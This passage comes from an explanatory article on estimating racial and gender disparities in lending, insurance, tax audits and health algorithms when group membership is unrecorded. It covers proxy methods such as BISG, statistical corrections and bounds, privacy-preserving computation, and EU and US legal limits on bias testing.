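The middle column shows what would happen if wrong labels only mixed the groups, with every driver paying their true group's average price. Of the people labelled Black, 74% were Black, 22% were White and the rest were from other groups. On average, the people labelled Black would pay $2.08 more than drivers who were truly White. The people labelled White also included some Black drivers and others, so they would pay $0.37 more than drivers who were truly White. The regression compares the two labelled groups, so the gap shrinks from $2.66 to $1.71.

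Xin and colleagues proved that mixing must reduce the overall spread between groups if mistakes are balanced, with as many Black people labelled White as White people labelled Black. They call the mistakes in their data comparatively balanced, although 140,072 Black voters were labelled White and only 82,036 White voters were labelled Black. Mixing alone still shrank every gap in the table.

In the last column, which uses the actual prices, the estimated gap for Black drivers is too large. BIFSG tends to assign people to the group that predominates where they live, so it is more likely to recognise Black drivers in mostly Black neighbourhoods and to label those elsewhere as White. Across the study's 100 ZIP codes, for every 100 Black voters above the number expected from the overall mix, the proxy's count was about 22 too high, on top of its average error. If insurance costs more in mostly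 Black neighbourhoods, the people labelled Black will have higher prices than Black drivers in general.

After adjusting for age and sex, the gap for Black drivers was still larger with proxy race ($3.26) than with self-reported race ($2.55). After a further adjustment for local income, poverty and unemployment, the gap was $2.27 with proxy race and $1.74 with self-reported race. For Hispanic and Asian drivers, the adjusted gaps were nearly the same with either kind of label.

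This dataset probably exaggerates the effect of geography, because its prices vary only by ZIP code, age and sex. A real insurer also bases prices on claims, cars and driving records, which would make location a smaller part of the price. The study shows that proxy labels can inflate a gap, but its 29% overestimate for Black drivers may not apply to a real insurer.

### Corrections that use only names and places

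The tester can replace the assumption behind weighting with one that fits the case better. Fisher and colleagues, who work at the firm Stratyfy, use a regression with the race probabilities themselves in place of labels. It assumes that name and place affect approval only through race. In the two-area example, where *a* and *b* are the approval rates for the two groups, the method amounts to solving two equations:

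$$0.8a + 0.2b = 54\% \qquad 0.2a + 0.8b = 66\%$$

The solution is *a* = 50% and *b* = 70%, so the method recovers the true gap of 20 points. But if approval depends only on area, the right-hand sides of the equations are 50% and 70%, and the method estimates a gap of 33 points when the true gap is 12.

The lender's records can't show which assumption is right. Approval rates would also be 54% and 66% if the lender approved those shares of applicants in each area regardless of group, and the true gap would then be 7.2 points. A tester who won't choose between the assumptions can only give a range of possible gaps.

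Fisher and colleagues tested the method on 54,248 mortgage applications in the Los Angeles area. Lenders approved Black applicants 86.9% as often as White applicants. Weighting with ordinary BISG probabilities gave estimates of this ratio that were typically off by 10.6 percentage points and made the groups look more equal than they were. The regression, using probabilities adjusted for the higher incomes of mortgage applicants, was typically off by 2.2 points.

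Part of that gain came from the income adjustment. The public records also lack surnames, so the researchers generated them at random from each applicant's race, which guaranteed that surnames had no separate effect on approval. In a different simulation, they let place affect approval directly, and the regression did worse than the simpler methods when living in one area changed the approval rate by around 30 points. Using surnames without addresses avoids this problem, but the estimates vary more by chance.

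McCartan and colleagues' method, Bayesian Instrumental Regression for Disparity Estimation (BIRDiE), allows outcomes to depend on where people live. It assumes that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race who live in the same place and share any other recorded traits, so it can compare surnames within an area. Suppose that in the first area, group A includes 90% of people with one surname and 60% of people with another. If the lender approves 52% of people with the first surname and 58% of people with the second, the approval rates that fit are again 50% for group A and 70% for group B. If approval depended only on area, both surnames would have the same approval rate, and the method would correctly find no gap within the area.

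In a test of BIRDiE on a sample of one million North Carolina voters, the share registered as Democrats was 54.6 percentage points higher among Black voters than among White voters. Weighting estimated this gap at 24.1 points, assignment at 32.5 and the better version of BIRDiE at 48.5, an error 80% smaller than that of weighting. More precise addresses improved the estimates only slightly.

Party registration is a favourable test, because a surname seldom affects which party a person joins. The assumption fails if a lender's staff react to the surname itself, or if outcomes differ between people of, say, Chinese and Indian origin, whom the census puts in one category. McCartan and colleagues suggest sorting surnames by likely national origin and checking whether the estimate changes.

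The method is already useful for government records that do not include race. McCartan and colleagues applied it to US tax data and found that Black and Hispanic filers claimed the mortgage interest deduction much less often than White and Asian filers. Differences in home ownership could not fully explain the gap.

### Corrections that need some known groups

Other methods require a sample in which people have stated their group. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues use such a sample to add the outcome to the proxy. If the lender approves group A less often, an approval is evidence that the applicant belongs to group B. One version of their method recalculates each area's racial mix separately for each outcome. Another trains a machine-learning model on the BISG probabilities, the outcome and other variables, such as income.

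In the two-area example, when approval depends on group, 500 of the 1,200 approved applicants (42%) belong to A. A proxy based only on area estimates the share at 47%. The estimated gap is correct if the average probability of belonging to a group matches that group's true share, both among approved people and among refused people. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues call this condition "mean consistency".

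The machine-learning version estimated approval rates more accurately than BISG for all four racial groups in a test on about 1.46 million mortgage applications from five states. Both methods had only census tracts, not surnames. In a test on about 200,000 North Carolina voters, the other version estimated the racial make-up of each party almost perfectly, while BISG and two of its variants consistently erred in the same direction.

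These tests used far more known cases than most testers would have. The mortgage model was trained on 70% of the applications, or about a million people whose race was known. A tester with a million representative records could measure the gap directly, without a proxy. The method is more valuable when a tester has only a few hundred or a few thousand records, so its performance at that size matters more.

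Fabris, Esuli and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes*, use quantification, which estimates how many people in a set belong to a group without needing to identify them individually. One such method labels everyone, then corrects the count using the labels' known error rates:

$$\text{true share} = \frac{\text{labelled share} - \text{false positive rate}}{\text{true positive rate} - \text{false positive rate}}$$

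In the two-area example, labelling everyone in the first area as A correctly labels 80% of A but also wrongly includes 20% of B. Of the 1,200 approved applicants, 540 live in the first area, so the labelled share is 45%. The corrected share is (45 − 20)/(80 − 20), or 41.7%, which is 500 people. The same calculation gives 500 members of A among the 800 refused applicants, so A's approval rate is 50%.

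If approval depends on area, the label's error rates differ between approved and refused people. Fabris and colleagues therefore fit a separate correction for each. These corrections stay accurate even if group sizes change after the tester collects the sample, as long as each group's members still resemble those in the sample. They can fail if, for example, members of A start moving to the second area.

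Quantification methods estimated gaps in selection rates better than assignment or weighting did in five kinds of test, designed to imitate problems such as changing populations and small samples. Two of the quantification methods also gave precise group totals while classifying individuals poorly. This helps protect privacy, because the tester can measure a gap without producing a reliable list of who belongs to which group.

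### What depends on these estimates

After the Ally case, the CFPB brought similar actions over car loans against Honda's finance arm and Fifth Third Bank in 2015 and Toyota's finance arm in 2016. Critics, including Republican staff of a House committee, attacked the use of BISG, and a study for a lenders' trade association found that the method overstated racial gaps.

Chen and colleagues show how assignment can produce such an overestimate. But according to Fisher and colleagues, the CFPB did not explain in its 2014 report on its use of BISG how it used the probabilities to estimate a gap. Without that information, an outsider can't tell whether the estimate in the Ally case was too high or too low. In 2018 Congress repealed the CFPB's guidance on this type of car lending, but not the law against credit discrimination.

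Proxies have since spread to insurance. A 2021 Colorado law requires insurers to test whether their use of external consumer data and algorithms leads to unfair discrimination. In September 2023 the state's insurance regulator published a draft test for life insurance with these steps:

1. Infer each applicant's race or ethnicity with BIFSG.
2. Run a regression of approvals and prices on inferred race, adjusting for policy type, amount of cover, age, sex and tobacco use.
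3. If a gap is statistically significant and exceeds a set size, look for the external data that contributes to it.

In June 2024, an industry group proposed an alternative that would let insurers choose other variables and other ways of inferring race. Xin and colleagues still described the state's test as a draft in March 2026.

New York's financial regulator took a looser approach in a circular letter of July 2024. It encourages insurers to measure gaps but doesn't prescribe a method or expect them to collect more data on race for this purpose. They may use the data they have or infer group membership with "accepted statistical methodologies".

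Colorado's draft combines BIFSG labels with a regression, as the North Carolina study did. In that study, before adjustment, the proxy overstated the price gap for Black drivers by 29% and understated it for Asian drivers by 14%. Errors like these could determine whether an insurer passes or fails when its true gap is close to the permitted size. Xin and colleagues recommend treating such results as a reason to investigate rather than as a definitive measure of discrimination. Investigating only after a failed test would still miss gaps that the proxy understated enough for the insurer to pass.

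## What can be concluded if the proxy cannot be trusted?

A tester who can't defend any of the assumptions behind a proxy can still work out the range of gaps between groups that is compatible with the records. This approach is called partial identification. The range is often too wide to be useful, but the tester can narrow it with assumptions that can be checked, or with some real data on group membership.

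### Counting the possible gaps

In the two-area example, a lender approved 54% of 1,000 applicants in one area and 66% of 1,000 in another. Group A made up 80% of the first area and 20% of the second, and everyone else belonged to group B. The records don't show each approved applicant's group.

The first area had 540 approvals but only 200 applicants from B. Even if the lender approved all 200, the other 340 approvals must have gone to A, so A received between 340 and 540. In the second area, B had 800 applicants, enough to account for all 660 approvals. A had only 200 applicants there, so it received between 0 and 200.

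| | If A received the fewest | If A received the most |
|---|---|---|
| A's approvals, first area | 340 | 540 |
| A's approvals, second area | 0 | 200 |
| A's approval rate | 34% | 74% |
| B's approval rate | 86% | 46% |
| B's lead | 52 points | −28 points |

The records are therefore compatible with a large gap in either direction. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, give the general rule. Among people with the same proxy value, let *g* be the share who belong to the group and *y* the share whom the lender approved. Then

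$$\max(0,\ g + y - 1)\ \le\ \text{share both in the group and approved}\ \le\ \min(g,\ y)$$

For the first area, this gives a minimum of 0.8 + 0.54 − 1, or 34%, and a maximum of 54%. The tester then adds up the minimums and maximums separately over all proxy values. The tester cannot narrow the resulting range without further information, because each value in it is produced by some possible arrangement of the applicants. Kallus and colleagues also derive ranges for gaps in error rates.

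Even unlimited records of the same kind would provably not be enough to determine the gap between the groups if some proxy value is shared by members of both groups and by both approved and refused applicants. In practice, this is true of almost any surname or address.

### What narrows the range

A better proxy narrows the range. If A made up 95% of the first area and 5% of the second, with the same approval totals, A would have between 490 and 590 approvals. B's lead would be between 2 and 22 points, so the tester would know that B did better without assuming anything about how the lender decides.

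A proxy that predicts the decision works just as well. If the lender had refused everyone in the first area and approved everyone in the second, A's approval rate would have to be 20% and B's 80%.

Kallus and colleagues tried the method on 14,903 mortgage applications from people with incomes of up to $100,000. They used the applicant's county, income or both as the proxy. Every range contained the true gap, which they knew from the applicants' self-reported race, but every range also included zero. Adding income to county barely helped. The public data had no surnames, so a tester using BISG might learn more than these results suggest.

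Their other case had a much stronger proxy. They built an algorithm that recommends a high or low dose of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, and tested it on the records of 4,891 patients. The proxy was variants of two genes that are related both to a patient's race and to the dose they need. From the range, the researchers could conclude that, among patients who needed a high dose, the algorithm recommended one less often for Asian patients than for others. When they added patients' other medications to the proxy, they could also conclude that it recommended a needed high dose more often for Black patients than for the rest. They still couldn't tell whether it worked better for Black or White patients.

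Assumptions narrow the range too. If the tester assumes that group membership and approval are unrelated within each area, the range shrinks to the weighted estimate of 7.2 points. A weaker assumption is that the lender approved B at least as often as A within each area. B's lead is then between 7.2 and 52 points, which is still a wide range, but B has the higher approval rate throughout it.

### How wrong would the probabilities have to be?

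In a sensitivity analysis, the tester starts with the weighted estimate and asks how large the errors in the group probabilities would have to be to overturn the conclusion. Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues (2024) developed this approach for health algorithms in *De-Biasing the Bias*, a study led by the University of Minnesota and the research institute RAND.

Suppose 1,000 patients have a disease and an algorithm misses 300 of them. Earlier research shows that 20% of people with the disease belong to a certain group. The tester uses names and addresses to estimate the probability that each patient belongs to the group. Based on these probabilities, the tester estimates that the algorithm misses 35% of the group's patients, compared with 30% of all patients.

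The answer depends on the average error in the probabilities among the 300 missed patients and among the 700 others, and mostly on whether those two errors differ. If the probabilities overstate the group's share by two percentage points among the missed patients and understate it by two points among the others, the group's actual false negative rate is 30.6%. If both errors are reversed, it is 39.4%. If the probabilities instead overstate the share by two points in both sets, the estimate is off by only half a point.

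In this example, the group's rate stays above the average unless the opposing errors exceed about 2.3 points. The tester can then ask whether errors that large are plausible. Wastvedt and colleagues also give a formula for an upper limit on the total error when the probabilities err in the same direction among both sets of patients. This limit can be very conservative. For the half-point error above, it is 13.5 points.

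The researchers applied their method to a replica of SCORE, an algorithm that selects women for osteoporosis tests, using 100,000 Medicare records. If errors in the group probabilities were unrelated to the algorithm's errors, some differences in false positive rates between racial groups remained even with large errors in the probabilities. If the two kinds of error were perfectly correlated and the probabilities misstated group sizes by 20%, the ranges of possible false positive rates for all four groups overlapped, so there might have been no gap.

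Wastvedt and colleagues consider unrelated errors more likely, because they see no reason why women with osteoporosis would have names unusual for their group or live in areas where few others belong to it. That is reasonable for names but less certain for addresses, because the data record only diagnosed osteoporosis, and diagnosis may depend on local access to bone scans.

The method is least useful for the smallest groups. BISG separates members from non-members well for the four largest US groups. For American Indians and Alaska Natives, it gives a randomly chosen member a higher probability of belonging to the group than a randomly chosen non-member only 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Chance also matters more in small groups, and in the study's simulations it usually caused more uncertainty than errors in the proxy did.

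### Two estimates that bracket the gap

A study of US tax audits shows how much testers can gain from assumptions they can check against real data. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) doesn't record taxpayers' race, so *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) uses first names, surnames and addresses to estimate the probability that each taxpayer was Black. Its data cover 148 million returns for 2014, of which the IRS audited about 780,000.

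The researchers calculated the gap in two ways. One was weighting, and the other was a regression of audits on the probability of being Black. In the lending example, weighting puts B's lead at 7.2 points and the regression puts it at 20. The true lead is between these two values if both of these conditions hold:

- Within each area, the lender approves B more often than A, so weighting gives too small a gap.
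- Within each group, the lender approves people in the mostly B area more often than people in the mostly A area, so the regression gives too large a gap.

If only one condition holds and the other is reversed, both estimates err on the same side and the true gap lies outside them.

Checking the conditions requires data on some people whose group is known. The researchers matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records that include self-reported race. Among taxpayers with similar estimated probabilities of being Black, the IRS audited Black taxpayers more often. Within each racial group, it audited taxpayers more often if their estimated probability of being Black was higher. Both patterns were statistically significant, so the true gap should lie between the two estimates.

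Both patterns have plausible explanations. Black Americans are less likely to be married than others, and unmarried people may face a higher risk of certain audits. Names and addresses only partly capture this difference in marriage rates. Some research finds that Black people with more distinctively Black names have lower incomes on average, which may also raise their audit risk.

Weighting gave estimated IRS audit rates of 0.43% for non-Black taxpayers and 1.24% for Black taxpayers, a gap of 0.81 percentage points. Regression gave a gap of 1.34 points. Black taxpayers were therefore 2.9 to 4.7 times as likely to be audited. Without the two conditions, it was impossible to tell which group the IRS audited more from the range calculated by the method of Kallus and colleagues.

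This argument is weakest where it generalizes from North Carolina to the whole country, because only 47% of North Carolina records had a unique match and the sample included only registered voters. However, the conditions also held after the researchers reweighted the sample to resemble the US population, and they found similar patterns in six other states. The conditions are less reliable for some smaller groups. Among taxpayers who didn't claim the credit described below, the true gap in North Carolina was slightly larger than the regression's estimate, which was supposed to be the upper limit.

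### Why the IRS audited Black taxpayers more

Most of the gap in audit rates came from people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to low- and middle-income workers. Black claimants were 2.9 to 4.4 times as likely to face an audit as other claimants. Among people who didn't claim the credit, the gap was only 0.10 to 0.18 percentage points. In the researchers' main calculation, different audit rates among claimants explain 70–73% of the overall gap, and Black taxpayers' more frequent use of the credit explains about another fifth. With other equally valid ways of dividing the gap, the share explained by different audit rates among claimants ranges from 32% to 83%.

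Software selects most of these audits, and race is not one of its inputs. To find the cause, the researchers used nearly 72,000 audits of randomly chosen taxpayers, which avoid the problem of selective labels. They simulated auditing the same share of EITC claimants, 1.45%, but ranked the claimants in different ways:

| Claimants ranked by | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited | Average underreported tax per audit |
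|---|---|---|---|
| IRS's actual selection | 3.00% | 1.04% | – |
| Overclaimed credits, as predicted | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |
| Overclaimed credits, if known exactly | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 |
| All underreported tax, as predicted | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |
| All underreported tax, if known exactly | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 |

The gap reverses when the target changes from overclaimed credits to all underreported tax. Credits are often too large because someone has claimed a child who doesn't qualify, for example one who lived elsewhere for most of the year. The researchers estimate that 27% of Black claimants and 16% of others made an error about a dependent. The largest amounts of unpaid tax come from people who hide so much business income that they appear poor enough for the credit, and these people are disproportionately not Black.

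As with the health score that predicted costs, much of the gap came from the outcome the software targeted. Prediction seems to widen the gap, since it is larger when the simulation ranks people by predicted overclaims than by actual ones. The researchers can't publish details of the real selection process, but when their simulation uses predicted overclaims, its audit rates come close to the actual rates for both groups.

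Changing the target would also raise the share of EITC returns with substantial business income from 3% to 93% of the audits. Auditing one of these returns costs the IRS about $370, compared with $23 for other EITC returns, so the IRS would need more money or would have to do fewer audits.

### What the tax agency did

The IRS (2023) told the chair of the Senate Finance Committee that its own work had confirmed the general findings. It promised substantially fewer audits of refundable credits. It also changed how its risk score uses information about where children live and began testing two other ways to select EITC cases.

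EITC audits fell by 53% between fiscal years 2023 and 2024, according to *IRS Increased Audits of High Income Individuals During FY2024* (2025), the law firm Fox Rothschild's summary of an inspector general's report. If the IRS had made this cut at random, the gap in audit rates between Black and other claimants would have shrunk, by the lower estimate, from about two percentage points to one, but Black claimants would still have been about three times as likely to be audited.

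Nobody has yet shown whether the new selection methods reduced that ratio. In May 2025, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration reported in *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* that the IRS had no results yet and had set no goals for measuring success. The IRS can repeat the researchers' calculation each year, so the missing race data is no longer a good reason for not setting such goals.

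### Can weak proxies be enough?

As with quantification, a tester can still work out the true gap from a proxy that is often wrong, if they know how often it is wrong. When the tester labels everyone in the lending example by area, 20% of the people given each label belong to the other group. If these errors are unrelated to the decision, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by 1 − 0.2 − 0.2, or 0.6, so a measured gap of 12 points means a true gap of 20.

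The tester usually learns the error rates from people whose group is known. *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes* (Zhu, Yao and colleagues, 2022) shows how to estimate them from three proxies without knowing anyone's group. Suppose two groups are equally large, and each proxy is right for 70% of people in each. If the proxies make their errors independently, any two of them agree 58% of the time, because both are right for 49% of people and both are wrong for 9%. The tester can calculate the 70% from this agreement, assuming the proxies do better than chance. Three proxies provide enough comparisons to find each one's accuracy, even if the accuracies differ.

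The method estimates error rates separately for approved and refused people, which allows the labels' errors to depend on the decision. In an experiment with the COMPAS data, it worked with proxies that were right only 69% of the time. Using race predicted from surnames without correction was misleading, because some models appeared to have a gap of 0.02 when the true gap was more than 0.10.

Zhu and colleagues prefer weak proxies because they reveal less about each person. But the requirement that proxies err independently is hard to meet. Proxies based on surname, first name and address may all misclassify a Black woman who has a typically White name and lives in a mostly White area. If such shared errors made the 70%-accurate proxies agree 80% of the time, the tester would conclude that they were 89% accurate. A true gap of 20 points would then appear as about 10, even after correction.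 Knowing the actual group membership of even a modest sample would help reveal this problem.

### When is it acceptable to guess?

A proxy can be objectionable even when it is accurate. In *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements*, Dong and Wang (2026) distinguish between whether a guess measures something well and whether anyone has the authority to make it. They argue that all gender prediction is illegitimate to some degree because it restricts people's ability to determine their own gender. A prediction should therefore never override what a person says about themselves.

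They use "imputation" for the narrower practice of predicting gender only to describe or audit existing systems and drawing conclusions only about groups. The guess is still illegitimate in their sense, but the measurement can be valid. For example, an employer who discriminates against applicants called Maria is reacting to the gender the name suggests, so guesses based on names could reveal this discrimination even if some of them are wrong about the applicant's gender identity.

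Testers who guess gender from names or faces usually assume that everyone is a man or a woman and that a name or face shows which, so they can't use these guesses to detect discrimination against transgender and nonbinary people. Dong and Wang therefore recommend imputation only when it helps fight discrimination in a way that other reasonable methods can't and testers keep the harm as small as possible.

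Keeping to this limit depends on the organisation, because the same probabilities can serve either purpose. BISG was designed to study health disparities, but an advertiser could use it to target individuals. In remarks on the audit changes, IRS commissioner Daniel Werfel said the race probabilities had been used to analyse past audits and understand the causes of the gap.

### Asking people

The most direct alternative is to ask people which group they belong to. Self-report is the best available measure of racial identity, but many people don't answer. In the pymetrics hiring records, only 40.2% of applicants gave their race.

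Missing answers distort the measured gap between groups if the people who respond had different outcomes from other members of their group. Suppose a lender approves 500 of 1,000 applicants from group A and 700 of 1,000 from group B, then surveys everyone. In group A, 60% of approved applicants reply but only 30% of refused ones do, so the approval rate among A's respondents is 67% (300 of 450). If B's approved and refused applicants reply equally often, the rate among B's respondents is 70%, which matches B's true rate. The measured gap is then about 3 points, although the true gap is 20.

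Asking before the decision prevents this problem, although people who expect a refusal may still be less willing to answer. Dong and Wang also point out that people may not want to disclose their group to an institution they distrust. Without group data, the tester can still compare the approval rates of people who answered and people who didn't. A large difference is a warning, but the absence of an overall difference doesn't rule out differences within each group.

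A tester can instead take a small random sample and work harder to get responses, for example by sending reminders and paying participants. With 400 people from each group and approval rates of 50% and 70%, the 95% interval for the gap is about plus or minus seven points, narrow enough to detect the gap. But if the IRS surveyed 400 Black and 400 non-Black taxpayers, it would expect only about five audits in one group and two in the other, too few to reliably detect a gap.

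For rare outcomes, combining the sample with the full records is better. *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features* (Elzayn, Black and colleagues, 2023) extends the tax study's bracketing method to gaps in false positive and true positive rates. The tester calculates both estimates from everyone's probabilities and uses the labelled sample only to check the two conditions. On voter data, this gave ranges up to 5.5 times narrower than earlier methods did. The sample must still be large enough for that check, and a few hundred people would rarely be enough for an outcome as uncommon as a tax audit.

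### Linking records and computing on encrypted data

Another organisation may already hold the missing data. In the tax study, Treasury economists matched names to voter records in a separate, protected environment and gave their colleagues only anonymised results.

A statistics office can do the same for a whole country. From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch student finance agency, DUO, used a risk profile to choose which students to investigate for fraud among those receiving a higher grant for living away from their parents. The profile considered students' age, type of education and distance from their parents' home. DUO had no data on students' ethnic background. Statistics Netherlands did, and it supplied totals by migration background to the auditors, Algorithm Audit, so neither they nor DUO needed to know any individual student's background. The totals showed that the profile had put students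 with a non-European migration background at a disadvantage compared with students of Dutch origin.

Linkage has its own errors. The office can count only people it can match, and the categories in its records may not be the ones that matter for discrimination. For example, a register of parents' birthplaces won't show that a student is Black if the student's family has lived in the country for generations.

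Encrypted computation can produce similar totals without any one organisation holding the full data. In a method called secret sharing, each applicant's device records membership of group A as 1 or 0 and splits it into two random-looking numbers. The lender gets one and an independent body gets the other. The two numbers add up to the true value once any hundreds are dropped:

| Approved applicant | Lender's number | Independent body's number | Sum without hundreds |
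|---|---|---|---|
| Member of A | 37 | 64 | 1 |
| Not a member | 82 | 18 | 0 |
| Member of A | 5 | 96 | 1 |
| Total without hundreds | 24 | 78 | 2 |

Each organisation adds up its column and publishes only the total. Combining the totals shows that two approved applicants belong to A, but neither organisation can tell which two. (Real systems use much larger numbers so that the count can exceed 99.) The protection fails if the two organisations secretly combine their lists. Encryption also doesn't reduce non-response, because applicants still have to state their group.

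### What European and US law allow

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation prohibits organisations from processing data on race, ethnic origin, religion, health or sexual orientation, with limited exceptions. Sex and age fall under ordinary data protection rules instead. Using a proxy might not avoid the prohibition, because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that the prohibition also covers data that reveal such information indirectly.

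The AI Act contains an exception for bias testing. Article 10(5) originally limited it to providers of high-risk systems, such as software for hiring or credit scoring. Regulation 2026/1744 moved it to a new Article 4a and extended it to systems that are not high-risk and to deployers, the organisations that use a system. The extension to deployers matters for tests of systems in use, because a bank or employer usually holds the records of decisions and outcomes, while the software's provider may not.

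Article 4a allows sensitive data to be processed only where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The organisation must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be enough. A partial identification range could serve as evidence. If a proxy leaves the gap anywhere between −28 and 52 points, a better analysis of the same proxy won't be enough to detect bias. The case for collecting sensitive data is weaker if the range is already 2 to 22 points.

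The organisation must also meet these conditions:

- It limits reuse of the data and applies up-to-date security, including pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.
- It allows access only to authorised people and documents that access.
- It does not pass the data to other parties or let them see it.
- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
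- It records why the processing was strictly necessary.

The ban on access by other parties protects the people in the data, but it could make independent audits harder, because an outside auditor may have to rely on totals that the organisation calculates. Deleting the data also makes it difficult to monitor a gap between groups over several years, unless the organisation keeps each group's totals.

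The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans US lenders from asking about race for most loans other than mortgages. Dong and Wang explain that the original aim was to stop lenders from discriminating on purpose, but the rules make an exception for lenders that test their own compliance. Under the AI Act, a European lender can collect data on race for a test if it shows strict necessity, while most US car lenders rely on the kind of guess that caused the dispute over the Ally case.

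### Privacy objections and replies

The US rule reflects a concern that anyone who holds data on race can use it to discriminate. But the tax audits show that a system without this data can still produce a large racial gap, and a lender that wants to discriminate can already guess race from names and addresses. Keeping the data from the people and software that make decisions reduces the risk of misuse while still allowing tests.

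Governments can misuse group data too, and a future government may be less trustworthy than the one that collected it. France is among the European countries that don't collect racial statistics, as part of a policy of treating citizens without regard to race. Access rules offer limited protection, since a government can change them. Deleting individual records after a test, or never assembling them in one place, protects people better. Having no data also does harm, mainly to people who suffer discrimination and can't prove it.

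Many people also object to an organisation guessing their race or gender without asking. Self-report leaves gaps in the data because some people choose not to answer, and filling those gaps with guesses overrides their choice. Secret sharing may persuade some of them to answer, if they believe nobody can see what they said.

Publishing only totals doesn't always protect individuals. If a report shows that a lender refused all three applicants from a small group in one town, anyone who knows that a neighbour was one of the three learns that the neighbour was refused. Statistics offices therefore often withhold or round small counts. This protects people in small groups, but it also hides the error rates for the groups on which a bias test has the least evidence.
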